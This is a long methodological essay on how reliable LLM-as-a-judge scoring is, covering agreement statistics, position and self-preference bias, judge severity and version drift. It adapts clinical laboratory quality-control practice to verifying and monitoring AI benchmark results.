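An exact-match statistic can be needlessly strict on a fine scale. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models grade each response three times from 0 to 100 and counted how often all three scores were identical. Scores of 84, 85 and 85 would not count as a match, though few users would care about the difference.

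The choice of agreement statistic matters even on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppose a judge grades a large set of outputs five times. A third of the outputs get the scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, a third get 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and a third get 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Two runs agree on half the outputs on average, and chance agreement is one third, so Fleiss kappa is only 0.25. But the judge's scores for the same output rarely differ by more than one point, and they clearly separate weak outputs from strong ones. The ICC is 0.55 for a single run and 0.86 for the average of five runs.

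### Clinical summaries scored five times

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) found much the same contrast when they tested whether language models could grade medical students' clinical summary statements. These short texts condense a patient's age, risk factors and symptoms into a description that points towards a diagnosis. The students wrote 122 of them, in English or German, about six simulated patients.

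The rubric had six components. Two, factual accuracy and whether the statement identified the patient, were scored 0 or 1. The other four were scored from 0 to 2 and covered the use of precise medical descriptors, the conversion of details into medical concepts, the narrowing of possible diagnoses, and overall quality. Two experts practised on 25 statements, graded the full set independently, and then settled their differences by discussion.

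Stadler and colleagues tested four models with four prompts each. The prompts either included three graded examples or did not, and either told the model to reason step by step or did not. They ran each of the 16 model and prompt combinations five times at temperature zero, which produced 58,560 scores. The table shows the simplest prompt and the fullest one, which explained the experts' grades for the examples.

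| Model | Prompt | ICC (average of five runs) | Fleiss kappa | Exact match with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simplest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Fullest | 0.99 | 0.99 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | Simplest | 0.92 | 0.59 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Fullest | 0.99 | 0.92 | 67% |
| Mistral Large | Simplest | 0.92 | 0.66 | 76% |
| Mistral Large | Fullest | 0.97 | 0.80 | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | Simplest | 0.88 | 0.32 | 48% |
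| Mistral 7B | Fullest | 0.92 | 0.52 | 60% |

Across all 16 combinations the ICC was never below 0.88, while Fleiss kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Both can hold because the two statistics answer different questions. The published ICC describes the average of five runs, in which random variation partly cancels out. The standard conversion to a single run is

single-run ICC = R ÷ (5 − 4R)

where R is the ICC of the five-run average. For Mistral 7B with the simplest prompt, 0.88 becomes 0.59. A student who got feedback from one run would receive scores of that lower reliability. The rest of the gap probably comes largely from near misses, as in the invented example above. Fleiss kappa counts a change from 1 to 2 as a full disagreement, while the ICC counts it as a small one.

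Stadler and colleagues suggest instead that the models' scoring scales may be offset from the experts' scale. This cannot be the explanation, because the ICC and kappa both compare a model only with itself. A model that scored every statement one point too low in all five runs would have the same ICC and kappa as one with no offset.

Self-agreement is a poor guide to correctness, as the last column shows. With the simplest prompt, Claude gave the same scores every time but matched the experts on only 59% of them. Mistral Large was much less repeatable but matched the experts on 76%. Mistral 7B did well on one component and poorly on another. With the simplest prompt, its AC2 (the version of AC1 for ordered grades) was 0.88 for medical descriptors, but its AC1 was only 0.04 for whether the statement identified the patient.

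These results come from one small set of 122 statements. The five runs for each combination took place within an hour or two, so they do not measure variation between days. The published confidence intervals for agreement with the experts mainly reflect differences between the six components, so they do not indicate how well a model would do on a different set. The study also did not include a new human expert graded against the same consensus, which would have shown whether 77% is good.

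### Steady judges that favour one position

Judges' self-agreement varies widely between studies. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The most consistent judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.563 and gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a much larger study, ran 17 judges at temperature zero on the same benchmark and found alphas from 0.888 to 0.992.

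Temperature may account for part of this difference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay grading, compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For 11 judges, the higher temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, but it shifted a judge's average severity by no more than 9 points in 1,000. Lowering the temperature or averaging more runs therefore makes a harsh judge's scores more consistent but leaves them about as harsh.

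Norman and colleagues tested for this problem directly, using 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, judges chose between two answers or declared a tie, and the researchers compared these verdicts with human preferences. On JudgeBench, judges had to pick the objectively correct answer, and on RewardBench, the one that people had labelled as better. To measure position bias, the researchers presented each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time, so they reported how far the share of first-answer choices was from 50%.

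| Judge | Self-agreement on MT-Bench (alpha) | Position bias on MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order, JudgeBench | Kappa with reference, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 37% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 2% | 0.88 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of any judge but also the worst position bias. An evaluator choosing a judge by test-retest reliability would have picked it over two far more accurate judges. High self-agreement does not imply bias, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had high self-agreement and little position bias.

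Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. On MT-Bench, the judges matched people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would require raw agreement of about 65%. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the percentages leave out every comparison that people called a tie. An evaluator should calculate raw agreement and kappa from the same outputs.

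The ranking of judges depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Scores on MT-Bench were so close that a small difference in kappa could move a judge several places. None of the judges showed much preference for longer answers, but the researchers used only one prompt template and English text. They also turned off or restricted the built-in reasoning of most models that had it, so these judges might do better in normal use. All the tests took place within five weeks, so they don't show whether the judges would drift over time.

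### Severity and favouritism

Some judges are harsh and others lenient. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, estimated how much this matters. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, and the same five models graded every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers modelled each score as

score = panel average for the model + question effect + answer effect + judge offset + residual

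A judge's offset is the difference between that judge's average and the average of all five judges. If an evaluator uses one randomly chosen judge and one answer per question, these offsets account for over 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score.

That figure applies to a single model's score. When the same judge grades two models, much of the judge's severity cancels out of the difference between their scores. In the published averages for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, the variance across the five judges was about 0.43 for Gemini's score and 0.34 for GPT's, but only 0.06 for the gap between them. That is still a standard deviation of 0.25 points, far larger than the average gap of 0.03, so one judge's scores could not establish which model was better.

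Favouritism does not cancel out. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked last by consensus but tied for first when it was the judge. GPT-5.2 also ranked itself first. A judge's severity could also change between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the answers, which costs no more than using one judge. They tested this by repeatedly drawing samples of five grades per MT-Bench question and checking which model came first.

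| Allocation of five grades per question | Samples in which the top model differed from the full panel's |
|---|---|
| One judge grades five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge grades each of five answers | 33% |
| Five judges grade one answer | 27% |
| Five judges take turns on five answers | 20% |

Rotation seems clearly worth using when a panel is available. But the researchers treat the panel's average as the truth, so a bias shared by all five judges would remain in the score, and their analysis could not detect it. The five judges were also the models being judged, so an evaluator who wants to avoid self-preference should choose judges from other model families.

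### Statistics that mix up the judge and the outputs

Human references are expensive, so evaluators are tempted to use reliability statistics that do not need them. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (a different Zhu), tested three such statistics on artificial answers to science questions, for which the correct grades were known. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu inserted a random subset of them into each of the 210 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim as present or absent and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

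One of the statistics was KR-20, which measures whether the lines of a checklist tend to agree about which answers are strong:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the K lines ÷ variance of the total scores)

KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct grades, which contain no errors. Someone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore have called a perfect grader unreliable. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at its measured 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

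The other two statistics can be mistaken for estimates of how often a judge makes the right pass/fail decision. At pass marks from four to seven claims, the judge was right 90% to 96% of the time, but the dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.52 to 0.74. Even for the error-free grades, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68, and the Livingston–Lewis method gave an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.85. The Livingston–Lewis method treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and counts chance variation in that sample as error, which is reasonable for an exam but irrelevant to whether a judge applied this checklist correctly.

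Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the correct grades, to see what a perfect grader would get. The judge's error rates are more informative. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, a leniency that no reliability coefficient revealed. The experiment used only one judge and artificial answers, and the usable answers covered just 13 questions. Counting the 30 answers without usable verdicts as errors would raise the error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%. But the main argument is mathematical and does not depend on these numbers.

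It applies to a more elaborate method, too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate a judge's behaviour from the quality of the outputs. Item response theory comes from exams, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Here the outputs take the place of students and versions of the judge's prompt take the place of questions. The probability that output j receives a grade of at least k under prompt p is

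P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−aₚ(θⱼ − bₚₖ)))

where θⱼ is the quality of the output as the judge perceives it, aₚ is how sharply the prompt separates good outputs from bad ones, and bₚₖ is the quality needed for grade k. The researchers tested seven judges with an original prompt and three light edits: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms.

Each judge needed a coefficient of variation (CV) below 0.1 across prompts and a reliability coefficient above 0.7, and none met both requirements on every criterion. Gemini 2.5 Flash met them for the helpfulness of text responses, with a CV of 0.03 and a reliability of 0.86, but its CV was at least 1.0 on every image task. On text, the judges mostly ordered outputs as people did but used the scale differently, which an evaluator might correct by rescaling the scores. On images, rescaling cannot correct the judges' scores because they had almost no correlation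 with people's.

Testing small changes to the prompt is useful, but both thresholds are doubtful. Choi and colleagues justify the 0.1 threshold partly by its use in analytical chemistry, where the CV describes repeated measurements of a substance. Their CV describes how much a variance differs among four prompts, so the chemists' limit has no clear meaning for it. Choi and colleagues also interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. But reliability depends on how much the outputs differ, as Zhu points out, and also on the rating scale. When GPT-4o judged the naturalness of dialogue, its reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

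### When the human reference disagrees with itself

These studies support the objection that a judge can give consistent grades that are wrong. Defenders of judges can reply that people are an imperfect standard too, so a judge that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

Pathologists can disagree with each other and with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast tissue they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer, but in only 53% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reports kappas from 0.23 to 0.78 between pathologists who graded an early form of breast cancer, most of them below 0.60.

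If two experts each independently mislabel 10% of pass/fail cases, they will agree with each other 82% of the time. A perfect judge will agree with either expert 90% of the time, and a judge as good as the experts will agree 82% of the time. Requiring 95% agreement with one expert would therefore reject a perfect judge. A better standard is the agreement between trained people on the same outputs. *LLM Judges as Raters* similarly compares judges' errors with the typical difference between two trained essay graders.

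A panel can provide a better reference. The majority of three such experts would be wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors were independent. But experts often make the same mistake on difficult cases, and a majority vote then helps less. *Pathology review in cancer research* (Freedman and Machin, 1993) advises that a reference panel is useful for checking which patients are eligible for a trial when local pathologists often disagree with the panel but its members agree well with each other. It adds that this situation is uncommon.

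Human disagreement is a good reason to lower the expected level of agreement, but not to skip tests for bias. An evaluator can detect some biases without any human reference. If a judge changes its verdict when two answers swap places, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, whatever people think of the answers. Random human disagreement also tends to cancel out over many outputs, while a judge that favours its own answers skews every comparison in the same direction.

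### A grading protocol

An evaluator can combine these checks in one procedure.

1. Fix the rubric, the statistic and any weights before grading starts. Let the human graders practise on outputs that will not count, as the experts on clinical summaries did.
2. Blind the graders. Remove the models' names, shuffle the outputs, and do not let graders see one another's grades or the judge's. If a judge compares two answers, present them in both orders.
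3. Duplicate the grading. Two people should independently grade the same sample, and some outputs should reappear later without a label, to measure self-agreement. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs of a judge, with stored replies turned off.
4. Adjudicate the disagreements. A third grader or a discussion can settle them, but the evaluator must keep the original grades and calculate agreement from those. A few outputs on which everyone agreed should go to adjudication as well, because graders can share a mistake.
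5. Report the full table of counts, including outputs without a valid grade, alongside any coefficient.

The sample should include enough outputs of each important kind. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, had three people grade 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing the requests. Two judges agreed on 96.3% of responses overall (kappa 0.942), but on only 92.4% when the request was covert (kappa 0.846). The human graders also agreed least on covert requests. These kappas exclude the roughly 5% of the 21,600 responses for which at least one judge did not return a valid verdict. Deliberately including more failures changes their prevalence in the sample, and therefore kappa, so evaluators should report how they drew the sample.

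Suppose a judge grades 200 outputs and the adjudicated reference is 180 good and 20 bad.

| Adjudicated reference | Judge passes | Judge fails | No valid verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 170 | 6 | 4 | 180 |
| Bad | 8 | 11 | 1 | 20 |

Among the valid verdicts, raw agreement is 93% and kappa is 0.57. The judge passed 8 of the 20 bad outputs (40%), which can't be worked out from either figure alone. The 95% interval for that rate is about 19% to 64%, so an evaluator who needs to know how often the judge passes bad outputs should add more bad outputs to the sample before relying on it.

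## Setting pass limits, verifying published claims and detecting change

A standard deviation shows how much results vary, but whether they vary too much depends on how they will be used. Laboratories therefore decide how much error they can accept based on what a test is for.

### Limits based on use

The largest error that a laboratory will accept in a result is the allowable total error. The laboratory compares it with an estimate of the error its procedure produces. Pereira (2025), in *New edition of CLSI EP46*, gives the formula that clinical laboratories mainly use:

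total analytical error = |bias| + z × within-laboratory standard deviation

Here z is 1.65 for a one-sided 95% limit and 1.96 for a two-sided one. Suppose a laboratory allows an error of 0.40 mmol/L in a glucose result near the prediabetes threshold. If its procedure has a bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the total error is 0.10 + 1.65 × 0.15, or 0.35, and the procedure passes. If the bias rises to 0.20 and the standard deviation stays the same, the total error is 0.45 and the procedure fails. As Pereira (2026) points out in *CLSI EP21 Reaffirms Total Analytical Error as the primary-principle for performance*, doctors do not experience bias and imprecision separately. They get a result that either is or is not accurate enough for a decision, so it makes sense to combine the two.

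Manufacturers more often measure patients' samples with both the new procedure and a better one, then find the range that contains the central 95% of the differences. This method does not require normally distributed errors. An evaluator could apply it to the differences between a judge's grades and experts' grades.

The allowable error itself can come from clinical outcomes, biological variation or the state of the art. Each has a possible counterpart in AI.

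| Basis | Laboratory limit | Possible limit for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An error too small to change a patient's treatment | An error too small to change a decision, such as which model to buy |
| Natural variation | Assay scatter that is small next to the patient's own variation | Judge scatter that is small next to the differences between a model's answers |
| State of the art | What good laboratories achieve | What careful evaluators achieve |

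A common rule is that an assay's CV should be at most half the patient's own biological CV. The assay then increases the total CV by at most 12%, since √(1² + 0.5²) is 1.12. If a patient's fasting glucose has a CV of 5.7%, the assay may have a CV of up to 2.85%. The judge in the earlier example would also pass, because its variance was 0.3 and that of the model's answers was 3.4, which makes its standard deviation about 30% of the model's.

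An outcome-based limit is usually the most convincing, but somebody has to work it out for each use. For example, if a company would switch models only for a gain of at least five percentage points, an error of five points could reverse its decision. The state of the art is the weakest basis for a limit, because even the best available evaluation may be too imprecise for the decision. Pereira distinguishes goals for improvement from limits, which are the minimum for safe use.

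A borrowed threshold such as "CV below 10%" is not justified by itself. It would be dangerous for blood sodium, which is normally about 135 to 145 mmol/L. If a healthy patient's true value were 140, an assay with a CV of 10% would give a result below 126 or above 154 about a third of the time. The same CV could be acceptable for a substance that varies by 20% within one person.

For AI too, the CV threshold can pass measurements that are too imprecise for their purpose and fail ones that are precise enough. A benchmark score of 55% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points has a CV of 5% and would pass, but a single run would be too imprecise for the company looking for a five-point gain. If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the CV is 25%. This measurement would fail, although it is easily precise enough to show that the rate is below 5%.

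### Five replicates on five days

A laboratory that buys a finished test can check the maker's precision claim with EP15. Carey (2015), in *What's New in CLSI EP15-A3*, tells users to specify the allowable total error first and derive an allowable standard deviation and bias from it. If the maker's claimed standard deviation is too large, the user needs a more rigorous study than EP15.

The user measures at least two samples with different concentrations, each five times a day for five days. An analysis of variance then gives the repeatability and the within-laboratory standard deviation, as in the 80-result glucose study.

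The user cannot simply require the result to be below the claim. If the true standard deviation equals the claimed one, the estimate will be higher about half the time by chance. EP15 therefore has an upper verification limit, for which Chesher gives the formula:

verification limit = claimed standard deviation × √(C ÷ ν)

For repeatability, ν is the number of independent comparisons, 5 × (5 − 1) = 20. C comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes how much estimated variances scatter by chance. With two samples and a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim, C is 34.2 and the limit is 1.31 times the claim. If the maker claims 2.8 mg/dL, the limit is 3.7 mg/dL, so an estimate of 3.3 mg/dL is consistent with the claim.

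Carey, Durham and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in the text of EP15, *User Verification of Precision and Estimation of Bias*, that the protocol has "relatively weak power to reject precision claims". If the true standard deviation is 30% above the claim, for example, each sample has only about a 44% chance of exceeding the limit. They therefore say that a developer should not use EP15 to establish a test's precision.

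The same 25 measurements give an estimate of bias. The user compares the average measurement with the sample's assigned value, using a verification interval that allows for uncertainty in both. If the average falls outside the interval, the bias is real, and the user has to decide whether it exceeds the allowable bias. Carey advises against control materials whose assigned value has no known uncertainty, because the user cannot tell whether a difference from that value is significant.

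### Checking a developer's published score

A benchmark score published without a standard deviation or the number of runs has the same defect. If the developer supplies these details, a user can adapt EP15.

1. Set the allowable difference. Decide how far the true score could be from the published one before it would change the decision.
2. Collect the claim. This includes the score, the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs, the items, the model snapshot, the prompt, the temperature and the scoring software.
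3. Run the benchmark five times a day for five days with the same items and settings. If possible, do this for two benchmarks of different difficulty.
4. Compare the standard deviation with the verification limit.
5. Compare the average with the published score, allowing for the uncertainty of both.
6. If the difference is both significant and larger than the allowable one, look for its cause, starting with the prompt and the scoring software.

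Suppose a developer claims 55% on the 100-item benchmark from the section on repeatability, with a standard deviation of 2.74 points (which that section rounded to 2.7). The verification limit is 1.31 × 2.74, or 3.6 points. A user who gets a standard deviation of 3.2 points has verified the precision claim.

Suppose the user's average is 50.5%, 4.5 points below the claim. If the developer ran the benchmark once, the published score and the user's average could differ by up to 5.5 points by chance, so the gap is not significant. If the developer averaged 25 runs, the margin is only 1.5 points and the claim is in serious doubt. With a single developer run, more runs by the user would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 5.4 points. These margins assume that scores do not shift from day to day.

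If the developer keeps the items secret, the user has to write similar ones, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. With 100 items in each set and 25 runs of each, the margin grows to nearly 12 points.

A score that passes this check agrees with the developer's, but both could be wrong. Carey and colleagues note that the observed bias reflects trueness only if the reference value came from a high-quality procedure.

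### How large a change must be

A doctor who compares two glucose results from the same patient needs a limit for the difference between them. Both results scatter, so the variance of the difference is twice the variance of one result. The reference change value is

1.96 × √2 × standard deviation

which is about 2.77 standard deviations. If nothing has changed, two results will differ by more than this only 5% of the time. For a patient's glucose, the combined CV of 6.2% from the earlier example gives a reference change value of 17%, so a result of 5.5 mmol/L would have to rise to about 6.5 before the doctor could be confident of a real change.

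For two single runs on the same 100 items, the reference change value is 2.77 × 2.74, or 7.6 points, so a model that scores 55% before an update and 61% after it may not have improved. Averaging five runs before the update and five after divides this value by √5, which gives 3.4 points.

This calculation assumes that both versions have the same, known standard deviation. If their standard deviations differ, the evaluator should replace √2 × SD with the square root of the sum of the two variances. If the runs took place on different days, the evaluator should use the within-laboratory standard deviation. A developer who checks ten updates against the 5% limit has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent.

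### Counting only differences larger than the spread

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, an October study from the software company EPAM Systems, use a stricter rule. They test models inside working applications, such as an agent that converts Oracle databases to PostgreSQL. They count a difference between two average scores as an effect only if

|difference| > range of the first set of repeats + range of the second set

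where the range is the highest score minus the lowest. They also add a tiny tolerance for rounding.

They wanted a strict rule because one apparent effect went from +23.3 points to −9.3 when they repeated the same experiment. They rejected an improvement of 18.7 points because the repeats had a spread of 20.3, but accepted one of 17.4 points on a measure with a spread of 12.3.

They then simulated the rule 40,000 times for each combination of true difference and number of repeats, and compared it with Welch's t-test, a standard test for the difference between two averages. The table shows the true difference that each method would detect 80% of the time, converted to points using a standard deviation of 2.74.

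| Repeats of each version | Range rule | Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 points | 9.6 points |
| 5 | 15.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 19.6 points | 3.6 points |

The range rule produces a false alarm 1.2% of the time with three repeats and less than 0.01% of the time with five or more. But it becomes less sensitive as the evaluator adds repeats, because a larger sample usually contains more extreme results. With five repeats, the two ranges add up to about 12.7 points on average, compared with a reference change value of 3.4.

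Grynets and colleagues recognise this problem and class differences that fail the range rule but pass Welch's test as "suggestive", which is not enough to justify changing the system. A single run counts as "unreplicated", however large the difference. Treating differences that pass only Welch's test as merely suggestive seems too cautious with ten repeats, because the test is then sensitive and its error rate is close to the intended 5%. The range rule is more useful as a quick screen when there are only three repeats.

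The simulation also gives a reason not to use one threshold for every measure. Grynets and colleagues used five repeats and a fixed threshold of two standard deviations, based on a reference measure. This threshold produced false alarms 11.5% of the time on a measure with twice the scatter.

### An audit with limits that the judge could not meet

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show what can happen when researchers set limits without first measuring the scatter. They wanted to study whether a model can tell from part of a written solution whether the final answer will be right. The model first had to pass stability tests with limits they had preregistered, or recorded before collecting the data. It failed in both campaigns, so they never began the study. The campaigns involved 52,988 request attempts, but the decisive results come from 31 groups of solutions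 and 100 repeated requests.

In one campaign, a model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge saw between a quarter and all of the steps in a solution and gave a probability that the solution's answer was correct. In an earlier version, the judge replied with A or B, and swapping the meanings of the letters tended to reverse its ranking of the solutions. Zhu and Zhang therefore asked every question with both letter assignments and averaged the results.

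The probabilities were then very repeatable, with a median change of 0.007 against a limit of 0.03, but the rankings were not. The median correlation between the original and repeated rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90.

The rankings were unstable because the four solutions were all right or all wrong in about 84% of the problems, so there was usually nothing to rank. The smallest gap between two probabilities in a group was typically 0.0000000003, so a change of 0.007 could easily reorder them. More repetition would not have solved this, since none of 500 trials reached the limit in a simulated design with 748,000 requests.

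In the other campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte. The full ranking was the same in 78 cases, short of the required 99. The judge put the same solution first in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions stayed in the same order. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, and a single swap was enough for a ranking to count as different.

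They then replayed the 100 requests under other conditions. The table shows how often two rounds gave the same full ranking. The figures are medians, except for the self-hosted model.

| Condition | Same full ranking |
|---|---|
| Original provider, two days | 80.5% within a day, 80.0% between days |
| Original provider, five later days | 81.5% within a day, 81.0% between days |
| Four providers, within a day | Mistral 74.0%, Qwen 77.5%, OpenAI 85.0%, DeepSeek 87.9% |
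| Self-hosted model, quiet server | 98.7% |
| Self-hosted model, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

Waiting overnight made no measurable difference, so the original 78% is not evidence that the model had drifted. Agreement within a day still varied across the five later days, from 78.0% to 82.5%, and nothing in the records would have identified the worst day in advance. The four providers served different models, so their figures cannot be used to judge which company's service is most stable.

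The self-hosted model ran on software designed to stop other requests from affecting its answers. Even so, disagreement rose from 1.3% on a quiet server to 10.8% under load. These figures exclude badly formatted replies, and counting those as disagreements raises the rates to 7.2% and 17.0%. The test shows that load can cause as much instability as was seen at the commercial providers, but it doesn't show that load was the cause there.

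Zhu and Zhang recommend running a pilot before setting any limit, to measure the normal scatter and the size of the differences the judge has to detect. A simulation can then check that a sound judge would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their requests would have shown that neither limit could be met. They also suggest combining several rankings into one measurement. In a simulation based on their data, two combined rankings were identical 98% of the time when each used five requests.

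The ranking task was unusually hard, which limits how far the results apply. The correlation of 0.40 mostly reflects solutions that were equally good, and a judge should do much better when comparing clearly different answers. When Zhu and Zhang built sets with one correct solution and nine containing known errors, the judge ranked the correct one above a wrong one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error, though the type of error mattered more.

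The finding that identical requests can produce different results is more general, because it appeared at all four providers. But the 12% to 26% rate applies to exact rankings of ten similar solutions. If a user needs only the best solution, the relevant figure is closer to the 95%. Whether that is enough depends on the consequences of choosing a different solution.

### Control charts and new reagent lots

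A test that passes its first checks can still change later, so laboratories plot their daily control results on a control chart, with lines at the mean and at two and three standard deviations on either side. If the results are normally distributed, about one in 22 falls more than two standard deviations from the mean, and about one in 370 falls more than three. Laboratories therefore commonly treat a result beyond two standard deviations as a warning and one beyond three as a reason to stop reporting.

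For the glucose control with a mean of 244.2 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 3.6, the outer lines are at 233.4 and 255.0. If the analyser started reading 3.6 mg/dL too high, a daily result would cross the upper line only about once in 44 days. Laboratories therefore also look for patterns, such as ten results in a row on the same side of the mean. Chesher warns against setting control limits from a short precision study, because the limits need to reflect longer-term variation.

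A laboratory knows when it is switching to a new lot of reagents, so it can test the lot before use. It measures the same samples with the old and new lots and compares the differences with a preset limit. Patients' samples are preferable to control material, which is processed and can react differently to a new lot. Control results may therefore show a shift that is absent from patients' results, or hide a real one.

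### Control items and model snapshots

An evaluator can use a fixed set of items as control material for a model and run them regularly with the same prompt, settings and scoring. For one run a day of the 100-item benchmark, the outer lines on the chart would be at 46.8% and 63.2%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes monitoring as a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. It also points out that the change may be in a search system or tool the model uses.

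Reacting to individual items would cause constant false alarms. In *PRISM* (2026), a system for maintaining chatbot prompts reruns all its tests every day and starts a repair if a test that used to pass fails. In the 100-item example, the model passes 30 items half the time, so an average of 7.5 items would pass one day and fail the next even if nothing had changed. The procedure in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is more robust. It runs each item several times, groups the items by risk, and compares each group's results with preset limits.

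Laboratories also run blank samples that should give no signal. Grynets and colleagues similarly score an agent that does nothing. An empty database conversion beat their real agent on every headline measure they had published by then, so they had to change the measures. They also found that a network outage had made 109 pieces of work look like failures by the agent. So an evaluator who sees a sudden drop should check for faults in the test before blaming the model.

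Using a named model snapshot makes unplanned changes less likely but does not rule them out. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They sent the letter "x" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. In tests on their own computers, this method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

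The method gives cheap warnings of change, but it needs probabilities that only 23% of the reachable services on one large platform returned. It also cannot identify the cause of a change or show whether the change affects answers that matter, so an evaluator who gets a warning still has to run the control items.

Zhu and Zhang recommend reporting how precisely an evaluation identified the model it tested. If only the model's name is recorded, the results support claims only about the period of the test. A snapshot from a provider fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not the software and hardware that run it. Running the model on the evaluator's own computers, with fixed software and a recorded fingerprint of the weights, gives the most control, though the evaluator must still test it under load. Identifiers from the provider are not enough, because DeepSeek's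 stayed the same throughout while about 12% of repeated rankings differed.

When a provider releases a new snapshot, the evaluator can treat it like a new reagent lot and run the old and new versions on the same items before switching. For a medical product, the update may also have to follow a change-control plan authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Replacing a judge

A new version of a judge needs the same check because it changes the instrument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals.

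| Update | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. This was the most serious problem, and the average would have hidden it.

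Zhang and Yang propose a check with about 200 gradings before a new judge goes into use. If only the average score has changed, the evaluator can adjust the scores. If the order has changed more than it does when the old judge repeats its gradings, the evaluator has to regrade the old outputs with the new judge. If the new judge's scores no longer distinguish between outputs, the evaluator should not use it.

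The choice of outputs matters for the same reason as the choice of samples in a reagent-lot check. On a small set that included specially constructed proposals, the new Gemma judge seemed 0.30 standard deviations stricter, nearly three times the shift on the larger set.

### Telling drift in the model from drift in the judge

If a judge's scores for a model fall, either the model or the judge may have changed. The evaluator can check the judge by keeping some of the model's old answers and having the current judge grade them again. Because the answers are the same, any shift in their grades must come from the judge.

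| Grades for stored answers | Grades for new answers to the same items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No detectable change |
| Same | Different | The model has changed |
| Different | Different | The judge has changed, and the model may have too |
| Different | Same | The judge has changed and may be hiding an opposite change in the model |

In both cases where the judge has changed, the evaluator should grade the stored and new answers with the same version of the judge before drawing conclusions about the model. A result counts as different only if it has shifted by more than the normal scatter.

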